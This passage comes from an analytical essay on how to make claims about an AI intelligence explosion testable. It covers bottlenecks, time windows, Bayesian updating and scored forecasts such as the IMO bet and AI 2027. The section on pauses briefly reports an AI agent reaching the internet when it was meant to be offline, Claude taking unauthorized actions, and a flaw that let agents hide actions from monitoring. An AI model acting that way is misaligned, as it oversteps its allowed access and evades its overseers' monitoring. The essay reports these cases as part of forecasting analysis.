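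The formula also weakens one of Anthropic's claims. Favaro and Clark say that even if Claude never develops good research taste, and people keep doing the "single-digit fraction" of the work that sets direction, the evidence implies "compounding acceleration". If the human share stays fixed, the speedup can be large but can't compound for long. In the 100-day example, doubling the AI's speed from 20 to 40 raises the total speedup from 6.9 to 8.2, and doubling the AI's speed again raises the total only to 9.0.

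Still, even a speedup of 6.9 would fit almost seven years of progress into one.

### When the ceiling moves

The ceiling of 10 holds only while people still have to do a tenth of the work. If AI learns to do half of that tenth, the ceiling rises to 20, and if it then learns to do half of what remains, the ceiling rises to 40. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer already reads every proposed change to the code. The company ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website.

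*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research in which AI can do a growing share of the tasks but people always keep some. The model can still produce an explosion with a fixed number of people and chips, because the limit set by the human tasks keeps rising as their share shrinks.

The ceiling depends on how far extra work on one task can substitute for missing work on another. If no substitution is possible, a human share of 10% limits research to 10 times what the staff could do alone, as in Amdahl's law. With the substitution Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about 370 times, and halving the human share raises it to about 2,200 times. A company would need unlimited AI labour to reach these limits, but they show how strongly the ceiling depends on the degree of substitution, which nobody has measured well.

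An explosion in this model also requires AI to get more research out of each chip. Otherwise, taking over more tasks only spreads the same chips more thinly. Tadepalli expresses both requirements as returns that must be above 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but both uncertainty ranges extend well below 1. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so the real odds could be lower.

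A company can also skip the human work without automating it. If the team in the 100-day project stopped checking results and let the AI start on whatever problem came next, the 10 human days would disappear and the project would take 4.5 days, making it about 22 times faster. Some of the results would be wrong, and a dangerous flaw could pass unnoticed into the next system. But a company in a close race might accept that risk, so a forecast that relies on the human bottleneck depends partly on companies choosing to keep humans involved.

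People can also judge one project while AI works on the next. The laboratory would then finish a project every 10 days and reach the ceiling of 10, but it could exceed that ceiling only with more people or less human work per project.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) mentions another way round the limit, which is to do more work in the same time instead of the same work faster (Gustafson's law). If people spend a tenth of each day giving direction and AI works 20 times faster than before for the other nine-tenths, the day produces 0.1 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.1 days' worth of the old work. Anthropic reports an example from April 2026, when Claude made over 800 fixes for a class of software errors. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years, and nobody would otherwise have done it. Such extra work is probably worth less per hour than the work it adds to, because people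 usually do the most valuable jobs first.

### Remove the AI, then remove the people

Two thought experiments can replace most of the argument about definitions. We can imagine removing the AI and consider how much progress would slow, then imagine removing the people instead and consider whether progress would continue. Laboratories could run small versions of both.

The losses from removing the machines and from removing the people need not add up to 100%. On Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra gives the example of farming. Without modern machines, harvests would probably fall by well over 90%. Without people, they would fall by 100%, because no one would run the tractors and harvesters. So a large loss from removing the machines doesn't show that they could work without people.

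Cotra names three milestones for AI research. *Adequacy* is the first time AI could make any progress without people. *Parity* is the first time that losing the AI would slow progress more than losing all the people. *Supremacy* is the first time that removing the people would speed progress up. She defines full automation as the point when the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and slow down by less than 25%, which falls between parity and supremacy. She thinks today's agents would probably get stuck within weeks if they worked alone, but she would not be completely shocked to learn that they had already reached adequacy.

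In the 100-day project, removing the AI cuts the pace by 86%, from 6.9 times the old speed to 1. If AI can't choose problems or judge results at all, removing the people stops the project, so it has not reached adequacy. If AI can do those jobs as well as people but takes twice as long, the project takes 24.5 days without people instead of 14.5, and the pace falls by 41%. In that case the project is past parity but still fails Cotra's 25% test.

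To run the first test, a laboratory could have some teams work without AI for several months while similar teams kept using it. Both groups should have the same total computing budget, so that the teams without AI could use more of it for experiments. The test should also last long enough for people to get back into practice at working without AI. Otherwise it would mostly measure the disruption of losing a familiar tool.

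In the second test, the laboratory would give its AI a computing budget and the task of building a better successor, and people could intervene only to stop it in an emergency. Early success could come from ideas people had before the test began, and Anthropic has many of those, so the AI should have to produce at least two generations of successors, with the second building on the first. Letting an AI build its successors unsupervised is also one of the dangers the test is meant to detect, so the laboratory should use small models in a sealed system. This would make the test safer but less informative about the largest models.

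The judge also has to specify which people must be absent. Cotra treats AI research separately from AI production, which includes the chip factories and power stations. For a claim about better software on existing chips, only the researchers and engineers need to be absent, but a claim that AI could keep growing without human society requires the factory workers to be absent too.

Claiming that AI is causing a takeoff requires the first test, with a stated threshold for the loss of pace, such as 80%. The second test is needed only for the stronger claim that the process no longer requires people.

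## Setting a time window that could prove the claim wrong

A claim can specify what will rise, how fast, and what people may contribute, and still be impossible to refute because it has no deadline. A single takeoff would confirm that "a hard takeoff will happen some day", but no number of years without one could refute it. The claim that "there will never be a hard takeoff" could be refuted but never confirmed. Adding a date makes both claims possible to settle. If the date is the end of 2035, and both sides agree on what counts as a hard takeoff, they will have an answer on 1 January 2036.

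In an old forum discussion, a sceptical newcomer asked how data could ever surprise people who believed in FOOM. Someone replied that believers should reconsider if no takeoff had happened by some year, usually 2100, or within a few years of the first AI smarter than humans. The newcomer compared the second condition, which sets no year, to a prediction that the world will end soon after astronomers spot an antimatter asteroid on course to hit it. That prediction might be right, but it gives nobody a reason to worry until they spot one.

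### Calendar deadlines, triggers and rolling windows

A calendar deadline, such as the year 2100, is easy to score, but it combines the question of when AI will be good enough to start the feedback loop with the question of how fast the loop will then run. If the deadline passes without a hard takeoff, the loop may be weak, or AI may have become good enough to start it later than expected.

*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, forecasts when AGI will arrive separately from how long it will then take to develop AI that clearly outperforms the greatest human geniuses in nine fields out of ten. The post defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It gives a 25% chance that the gap between the two will last less than a year, 50% less than four years and 75% less than ten.

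The two median forecasts could be combined into one claim that AGI will arrive by 2034 and genius-level AI within four years after that. If the two parts are independent, the claim has a 25% chance of being right. There is a 50% chance that AGI does not arrive by 2034, and a 25% chance that it does but genius-level AI takes more than four years to follow. Two-thirds of the possible failures would therefore come from AGI arriving too late, which would not test the speed of the loop.

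A triggered window avoids this problem because the clock starts at an event, such as the arrival of AGI. If the window closes without a takeoff, that counts against the loop itself. But if the event never happens, the claim is never tested.

The trigger also has to come well before the outcome. If the time window starts only when an AI is "capable of explosive self-improvement", the claim is true almost by definition. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a related criticism of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, arguing that a theory with predictions about future superintelligent AI but none about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". The paper is criticizing the book's argument about AI's goals, but the same criticism applies equally to a takeoff claim whose trigger is superintelligence. Such a claim could still be true, but it is hard to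 see how anyone could justify being very confident in it.

A rolling window has a fixed length and moves forward with the calendar, as in "five years of progress in any twelve consecutive months". It can catch a burst of progress without anyone predicting when the burst will start. But it needs a final date, or the claim can never be proved wrong. It also gives measurement errors more chances to look like a takeoff, since ten years of monthly data contain 109 overlapping twelve-month periods.

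Some forecasters use a rolling window less helpfully, by saying every year that a takeoff is likely "within the next five years". Scoring each forecast when it falls due fixes this. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance of a takeoff in the next two years, and makes the same forecast every two years for a decade. If the forecasts were right, the chance of no takeoff in any one period was 80%, but the chance of none in the whole decade was only 33%.

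| Window | Example | What a failure counts against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar deadline | A takeoff by the end of 2035 | The date, and possibly the loop | Late AI looks the same as a weak loop |
| Triggered window | A takeoff within 24 months of a named event | The speed of the loop | The event may never happen |
| Rolling window with a final date | Five years of progress in any twelve months before 2036 | The date, and possibly the loop | More chances for a false alarm |

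### How far a failure should lower belief

If a time window passes without a takeoff, the claim that one would happen in that window is false. The hypothesis behind the claim is usually only weakened, because few people are certain that a takeoff would happen within a particular window. The more likely a takeoff was in that period under the hypothesis, the more its absence weakens the hypothesis.

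Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the hypothesis that AI research speeds itself up enough to cause a takeoff at some point. Out of 100 equally likely worlds, the hypothesis is then true in 50. If it implies an 80% chance of a takeoff inside the window, 40 of those 50 worlds have one and 10 don't. The other 50 worlds don't have one either. If the window passes without a takeoff, 60 worlds remain possible and the hypothesis is true in 10 of them, so belief in it should fall to about 17%. If the hypothesis implied only a 30% chance, 35 of its 50 worlds would have no takeoff in the window, and belief should fall to 35 out of 85, or about 41%.

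In general, if *p* is the starting belief and *h* is the chance that the hypothesis gave to a takeoff inside the window, then

belief after a quiet window = *p*(1 − *h*) / (*p*(1 − *h*) + 1 − *p*)

| Chance given to a takeoff in the window | Belief after one quiet window | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 33% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 80% | 17% | 4% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.2% |

The last column assumes that the second window is an independent test with the same odds as the first. If both windows failed for a shared reason, such as a worldwide chip shortage, the column counts the second failure too heavily against the claim.

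Forecasters should publish *h* before the window opens. Otherwise, someone who set *h* at 80% at the start can remember it as 30% afterwards, and remain 24 percentage points more confident in the claim than the evidence justifies.

A success can also be ambiguous, because a company might have produced the same result by buying more chips. Suppose the chance of this is 20% if the hypothesis is false. If *h* is 80%, a success then raises belief in the hypothesis from 50% to 80%, rather than to 100%, and a failure lowers it only to 20%.

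If the claim predicts five years' worth of improvement, the window must be shorter than five years, because ordinary progress would deliver that gain in five years anyway. But a window of a few months is too short to tell explosive growth from ordinary exponential growth, and may close before the laboratory has trained a single new model.

When a prediction with a short window fails, belief may also shift towards a slower takeoff instead of no takeoff. On the figures in *My AI Opinions*, if a year passes after AGI without genius-level AI, the chance that it arrives within four years of AGI falls from 50% to 33%, while the chance that it arrives within ten years falls only from 75% to 67%.

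### Whether sixty quiet years count as a failed test

Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and it hasn't happened. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) treats this as evidence against the idea, arguing that sixty years without sustained self-improvement demand "a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about a near-term catastrophe.

The size of that update depends on whether the trigger had been met. Good predicted that an intelligence explosion would follow a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity, and no such machine existed in those years. Under his hypothesis, a takeoff therefore had almost no chance of happening before 2025, so its absence should hardly change anyone's belief in the hypothesis. Even someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the trigger had secretly been met, and an 80% chance of a takeoff if it had, should lower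 their confidence in the hypothesis only from 50% to 48%.

El Louadi anticipates the reply that AI had not yet reached the critical threshold. He answers that scaling laws, which relate a model's errors to the computing power and data used to train it, have stayed smooth across more than six orders of magnitude. But these laws don't involve time, so if AI made research ten times faster, a laboratory could move along the same curve ten times as quickly. His graph of progress has a similar flaw, because he calculated the line for observed progress from the growth in training compute and a scaling law. That line would have stayed smooth even if AI had started discovering better algorithms very quickly.

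The sixty years count against claims with an earlier trigger. If every program that could improve itself were bound to explode, Eurisko would have done so in the 1980s. According to El Louadi, experiments designed to test self-improvement have produced modest gains that levelled off after one or two cycles. These results count against the view that weak systems would take off, but not much against Yudkowsky's, since he said in 2008 that weak loops would stop.

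A sceptic in another old forum thread proposed a better test using such loops. The poster argued that the rise of human intelligence had been the universe's "one and only foom", because capability normally grows by a steady amount with each doubling of resources. When readers asked what could refute this, the poster named sustained faster-than-exponential improvement in any field where people had partly closed the loop, such as programming tools or chip design. Both sides could check for this years before anyone builds a superhuman machine. One reader pointed out that "a steady amount" could mean the same number of points or the same percentage, which would change the test.

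Laplace's rule is one formal method for learning from things that haven't happened. It gives an event that has failed to occur in *n* trials a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of occurring in the next one. If each of sixty years of research was a trial, the chance for the following year is 1/62, or about 1.6%. A report on AGI forecasts, published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found severe problems with applying the rule this way and developed a family of alternatives. For takeoff, the bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a trial. If the trials start only when the trigger happens, there have been none, and the rule gives only its starting value of 1/2.

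Supporters can abuse this defence by naming a trigger, seeing it happen, and then deciding that the real threshold was higher. If they do this, they should record that the original claim failed before making a new one.

### Disputes over the trigger

Elon Musk declared in February 2025 that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman wrote that June that "the takeoff has started". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes both and asks whether AI has crossed the threshold. If a twelve-month window opened with Altman's statement, it closed in June 2026, but anyone who disagreed that the takeoff had started could ignore the result.

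Definitions of the intelligence explosion often leave its threshold unspecified. For example, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the process as becoming self-sustaining "past a certain point" but doesn't specify where that point is.

The claim should name an observable event that starts the time window, the measurement that will detect it and the person or organisation that will judge whether it has happened. It should also set a deadline for that event, or supporters can wait for it indefinitely. The judge should rule when the event happens, because once the window closes, both sides will know which ruling would help them. If people can't agree on one starting event, they can time a separate window from each of two events and publish both results.

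### Pauses and laws

A company or government might stop the loop before the window closes. Supporters could then say that the takeoff would have happened if people had let it, and they might be right. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are useful cases for deciding how to score a window that was interrupted this way.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold after that, but smaller training runs continued. On 20 September, an AI agent that was supposed to be working offline got onto the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training,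 evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some of its AI work after security incidents and has resumed most of it, and that neither company "is stopping".

The two OpenAI pauses lasted 25 days at most, or about 7% of a twelve-month window, so they would be hard to blame if no takeoff occurred. The run that stayed on hold is a bigger problem, because a supporter could argue that it was the one that would have led to takeoff. A critic could answer that OpenAI and its competitors were still training other models.

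Whoever makes the claim has to state in advance whose pause counts. If the claim is that a takeoff will happen at any laboratory in the world, one company's pause doesn't stop the clock. If it concerns a single laboratory, the clock could stop whenever a law or a publicly announced safety decision halts all training of that laboratory's most capable models for at least 30 consecutive days. Neither of OpenAI's pauses would qualify. If such stops add up to more than six months, the test should be void.

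Shorter interruptions are likely to become routine. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that under the company's new monitoring rules, staff must pause a run unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. These delays and computing demands are part of building AI in 2026, so forecasters should allow for them in advance rather than use them as excuses later.

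A failure within the self-improvement loop shouldn't pause the time window. If a laboratory runs out of ideas, chips or money, it has hit the kind of limit sceptics predicted. Requiring laboratories to announce any safety pause publicly when it starts makes it harder to relabel a failed project as a safety pause later.

A good pause clause, which voids any window in which somebody stops the loop, also makes the remaining tests more informative. Suppose that if the hypothesis is true, a takeoff has an 80% chance of happening when nobody interferes, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will stop the loop. Without the clause, the chance of a takeoff under the hypothesis is only 40%, so a window without a takeoff lowers a 50% belief in the hypothesis only to about 38%. With the clause, an uninterrupted window without a takeoff lowers it to about 17%.

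### Hidden progress and exhausted tests

A laboratory might reach the target without telling anyone. OpenAI restarted its training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A three-week delay matters much more in a forecast that lasts a few months than in one that lasts ten years.

Even a laboratory may not know everything its AI is doing. Reuters reported that the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards.

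Secrecy weakens the evidence from a window in which no takeoff is seen. Suppose the hypothesis gives an 80% chance of a takeoff in the window, but a quarter of takeoffs would stay hidden until after the scoring date. Seeing no takeoff would then lower a 50% belief in the hypothesis to 29% instead of 17%. An outside evaluator with access to the laboratory's models and computing records would reduce this problem. If the evaluator had that access and found no takeoff, the claim should fail, even if supporters suspect there are hidden projects elsewhere. If the laboratory refused access, the test should be void because it was never run.

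Someone whose forecast fails can also argue that the test ran out of difficult questions. El Louadi interprets the shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for AI models, as diminishing returns, because they fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 although research spending rose several times over. But no model can score above 100%, and the best ones were already at around 90%. The smaller gain is the larger improvement if we measure the share of mistakes removed. A model that climbs from 44% to 60% removes about 29% of its mistakes, while one that climbs from 90% to 93.6% removes 36%.

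A test's maximum score could also hide a takeoff. The people making the claim should choose a test on which current models score far below the maximum, and name a harder replacement in advance. They should switch before scores bunch near the maximum, and give both tests to the same models for a while so that they can relate scores on one to scores on the other. If models reach the maximum and there is no replacement, the result is void, because slow and fast progress would both produce a flat score.

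### Gains that fade and takeoffs nobody can score

If progress surges and then stops, supporters may say that the takeoff began and critics that it failed. Liu and colleagues point out that demonstrated gains in a system's ability to improve AI don't imply sustained acceleration if they cover only a few generations.

A short surge can be enough to meet a minimum total gain. Suppose the target is five baseline years of progress (five years' worth at the pace before the speedup) in twelve months. A laboratory could work at 17 times the baseline pace for the first three months and at the baseline pace for the other nine. That makes 4.25 + 0.75 = 5 baseline years, which meets the target even though the surge ended nine months earlier. Requiring at least as much progress in the last six months as in the first six would exclude this case, because the first half brings 4.5 baseline years and the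 second only 0.5.

The most extreme takeoff might leave nobody to score the claim. This biases the evidence, because if a takeoff would kill everyone, any track record people can read will show that it hasn't happened. Wagers on such a takeoff have the same problem, since nobody would be left to settle them if it happened.

The best available answer is to set the target well below the level at which AI could overpower people. Five baseline years of progress in one year would be alarming, but somebody would probably still be around to measure it. No scoring rule can help if Yudkowsky is right that the last step could be very sudden, because AI might then go from below the target to far above it before the evaluator could publish anything.

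### A complete claim

The following invented claim uses a triggered window, with a rolling twelve-month window inside it.

> The window opens when METR publishes, between 2027 and 2030, the first controlled trial in which removing AI at least halves the pace of research at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Within 24 months of publication, that laboratory will make as much AI progress in twelve consecutive months as five years would bring at the 2024 pace, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index or its agreed successor. The last six of those twelve months will bring at least as much progress as the first six. In a repeat trial, removing AI will cut the pace of research by at least 80%. The claim can hold even if people take part in the research, and whether there was any warning doesn't matter. Qualifying stops extend the window by up to six months. The estimated probability that the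 claim is true, unless it is void, is 70%.

The 80% figure follows from the target of five times the baseline pace. A laboratory working at that pace would fall back to the baseline if removing AI cut its speed by 80%, so AI would account for the whole speedup.

The 24-month window is long enough for the laboratory to reach the target with moderately strong feedback, but not with weak feedback. Suppose the pace starts at twice the baseline when the trial appears. If the pace doubles after every two baseline years of progress, the laboratory reaches the target with about two months to spare. If it doubles only after every four, the laboratory makes four baseline years of progress in the window, and the claim fails.

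METR would have six months after the window closes to publish its findings. These are the main possible results:

| Observation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The laboratory meets the target, progress does not slow in the second half, and removing AI cuts the pace by 85% | Confirmed |
| The best twelve months bring three baseline years of progress | Refuted, although progress was fast |
| The laboratory meets the target, but removing AI cuts the pace by only 40% | Refuted, because AI was not the main cause |
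| The laboratory makes 4.5 baseline years of progress in six months and half a year in the next six | Refuted, because the gain faded |
| The laboratory runs out of money and stops training | Refuted |
| No trial meets the trigger by the end of 2030 | Void |
| A law halts the laboratory's frontier training for nine months | Void |
| The laboratory withdraws METR's access before the window closes | Void |
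| The index reaches its ceiling and nobody has agreed on a successor | Void |

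## Learning from dated forecasts, wagers and economic tests

Several people have set dates, odds or scoring rules for parts of the takeoff question, and some results are already available, though nobody has yet run a test as complete as the invented one above.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled in 2021 to find a bet that bore directly on takeoff, so they staked their credibility, but no money, on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which school students attempt six hard problems. Christiano (2022) recorded the odds in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually problem 6, in one of those years.

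Before the last contest, Christiano wrote detailed rules on the page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. The AI had to be built before 15 July 2025. It had 4.5 hours for each day's problems and got no partial credit. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best.

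On 19 July 2025, Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quoted an OpenAI researcher's announcement that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level under the contestants' rules, without tools or internet access. Christiano confirmed the result, and the Manifold question resolved to yes. He and Yudkowsky had never quite agreed on the deadline, but the result came early enough for either version. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the technical capability existing "by end of 2025", and Christiano would have given about a 10% chance to a version that allowed attempts at the 2025 problems until December.

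Yudkowsky had given twice the probability that Christiano did to an AI winning gold. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should therefore now give Yudkowsky about 67% of their trust, if this bet is their only evidence. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have received only 52%. Christiano added that a smaller update would be reasonable, since neither man had thought about the question very carefully.

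He also said in advance how gold would change his views on takeoff, which forecasters rarely do. It might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort and less on the smooth scaling of machine learning. Combined with his 8% forecast for gold, those figures imply that he thought gold was about 13% likely if a hard takeoff was coming and 6% likely if not. They also imply that a failure would have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff only from 30% to 28%.

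Christiano had said he would update less if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That is roughly what happened. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* notes that the 2025 contest had one extremely hard problem, which the AI systems didn't solve. It attributes the gold mainly to greater reliability on easy and medium problems. By his own rule, Christiano's probability of a hard takeoff should have ended up between 30% and 50%.

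The result has even less bearing on whether AI can speed up AI research. Christiano warned in 2022 that the bet would provide little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had been investing in theorem proving. Part of his error was about the exam itself, because he raised his odds within a week of looking at old problems and medal thresholds, before AI had improved.

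A bet on economic growth would have been closer to the subject. Christiano offered a 25% chance that automation would cause four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. But he recognized that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

### Nordhaus's signs of an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus modelled an economy in which growth accelerates sharply once computing and AI cross some boundary, and looked for signs of such a takeoff in economic statistics. Whether it happens depends mainly on how easily information can replace other inputs, such as human labour. If it can replace them easily, productivity growth should rise and the share of income going to owners of capital should approach 100%.

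Futurism reported that two of the seven indicators in the 2015 version of Nordhaus's paper met the conditions for a singularity. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was "not near", and he reached the same conclusion in the version published in 2021, which used six tests. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, takes "not near" to mean not before 2100.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates Nordhaus's exercise every month. It keeps three of his six tests (productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital) and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. For each of its twelve indicators, the researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019 and simulate later values, assuming the indicator stayed around its 2010 level. A result above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence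 of transformation, and one above 80% as mild evidence.

| Rating on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in total productivity and in labour productivity; two measures of capital's share along supply chains; energy consumption |
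| Contradictory | None |

The Lab sees "no decisive evidence" of transformation. Both strong results come from shares that have kept rising as they did before 2019. Because the Lab compares indicators with a flat line, an indicator can get the top rating without accelerating. It chose this baseline deliberately, because it counts a persistent trend as evidence, but FOOM requires acceleration.

One of the tests that the Lab dropped has a more basic problem, which is that it can't be used until people agree on which direction of change would count as evidence. Nordhaus expected the ratio of capital to output to rise as a singularity approached, but the Lab thinks it would probably fall in the end, as each machine produced more.

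These tests have no deadline, and a neutral result is little guide to even the next few years. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to economic growth this year and its contribution doubles every year. After three years it adds 0.8 points, which would be easy to mistake for an ordinary boom, but after seven it adds almost 13. A neutral result is useful evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy, but poor evidence that it won't do so before 2100. The tests also can't detect a feedback loop that is still confined to a few laboratories.

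### AI 2027 and its authors' scores

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues made many dated predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario they published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at a fictional company, OpenBrain, and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario has AI making software research 1.9 times faster at the end of 2026.

The authors score the scenario by its pace. If an indicator takes twelve months to make the progress that the scenario expected in six, its pace is 50%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Some of its comparisons were:

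| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the results are averaged. Averaging the fifteen individual predictions instead of the categories raises the pace to 75%, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power. METR's time horizon was at 104% of the pace of one forecast curve and 66% of another. The two curves differ because the graph first published contained an error.

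The authors originally forecast that the takeoff would start in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the forecast pace, it would start after about 32 months, in December 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved the start to mid-2028.

By August 2026 the score had improved. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. However, they had removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the disappointing SWE-bench result, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. They also recorded clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, security at AI laboratories was worse than predicted, and a survey showed no rise in how much AI was on the public's mind.

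FutureSearch, whose forecasters had expected slower progress in 2025, found many of the scenario's specific predictions "scarily close" to reality a year later. This is good evidence that the authors understood the run-up to a takeoff, but much weaker evidence about the takeoff itself, because revenue and benchmark scores could have followed the same path even if the feedback loop were weak. In February the authors doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

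A pace score also can't refute the scenario, since any progress is some percentage of the predicted pace. The simplest remedy is to judge the scenario by its original date as well. If there is no superintelligence by the end of 2027, the scenario's main prediction has failed, even if a version at 75% speed is still possible.

The August update deals more directly with AI's contribution to its own development by forecasting when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival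 date of about May 2028.

The date depends heavily on today's speedup, and the evidence Kokotajlo considered ranges from 1.04 times to 4 times. With the same doubling time, starting from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to autumn 2027. The forecasts also now assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so a law or pause that slowed it would leave them untested.

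### Clark's 60% by the end of 2028

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave about a 60% chance that a frontier model would be able to train its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028 (Clark 2026, *Automating AI Research*). He gave 30% for 2027 and didn't expect it in 2026. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, these figures imply a 43% chance that it will happen during 2028.

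Clark described the event in several ways. At the start of the essay, the AI only has to be powerful enough that it "could plausibly" build its successor. Near the end, it has to be able to train one. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he said a user would be able to ask the AI for a better version of itself and it would produce one "completely autonomously". A model that followed a training recipe written by people and produced a successor no better than itself would meet the second description but not the third. Settling the forecast requires a single wording and a judge with access to the laboratories' internal work.

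Clark thinks that if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, this will have revealed a fundamental deficiency in current AI methods that only human invention can fix. That conclusion is too strong for a 60% forecast unless he expects nearly every miss to have that cause. Suppose he gives a 20% chance that current methods have such a deficiency. Out of 100 equally likely worlds, the event happens on time in 60, the deficiency prevents it in 20, and progress is merely late in the other 20. A miss would then raise the chance of a deficiency from 20% to 50%.

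A success would come close to meeting the strict definition of recursive self-improvement, which doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff.

In October Clark told an International Monetary Fund audience that "the singularity is here", as he recorded in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026). He meant that AI had started to speed up science as a whole. Unlike the May forecast, this claim came with no date or scoring rule, so events can't prove it wrong.

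### Public questions on takeoff speed

Forecasters on sites such as Metaculus estimate the speed of takeoff directly. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asked how long would pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In late 2025 the estimate from 332 forecasters was 32.6 months. For a similar question about a "superintelligent oracle", the estimate was 22.4 months, with a range from 5 months to 13 years. The first question isn't due to resolve until 2200, so most of the forecasters will never learn whether they were right.

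A Manifold question on fast takeoff has rules that are easier to meet. A system counts as AGI if there is a "general consensus among experts" that it qualifies. It must then cause disruptive change, such as new energy technology, mass layoffs or solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics, and it is enough "if only one or two things on the list occur". AI has already helped solve long-standing mathematical problems, so the disruption condition could be met without unusually fast progress. The result would then depend on whether experts agreed to call the system AGI.

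Another Manifold question is whether superintelligence will follow AGI within six months, with polls of the site's users deciding when each has arrived. The polls on AGI don't define the term. When the question opened, a third of respondents already thought weak AGI existed, and the trend pointed to a consensus by February 2025. The question therefore measures how quickly opinion changes. If users took three years to accept that AGI had arrived and then recognised superintelligence at once, the answer could be yes even after a slow takeoff.

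### Faults that recur

The table compares the tests on three points that decide how much anyone can learn from them.

| Test | What it measures | Would the two sides expect different results? | Can people still score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | Mathematical ability | Slightly: 16% against 8% | Already settled |
| Nordhaus's indicators | Effects on the economy | Not by any stated date | Yes, but with no final verdict |
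| *AI 2027* | Mostly the run-up to takeoff | Yes, on superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Yes, if the original date stands |
| Clark's forecast | Whether AI can do the whole job | Yes | Only with a single wording and a judge |
| Manifold's six-month question | Users' opinions | Perhaps | Yes, but about opinions |

Most of these tests measure by-products of AI progress, because by-products are public and the feedback loop is mostly hidden inside companies. A useful check is whether the same result could have occurred if people had done all the AI research themselves. The Olympiad medal could have been won that way, so it can show that AI is improving quickly, but not that AI is causing the improvement.

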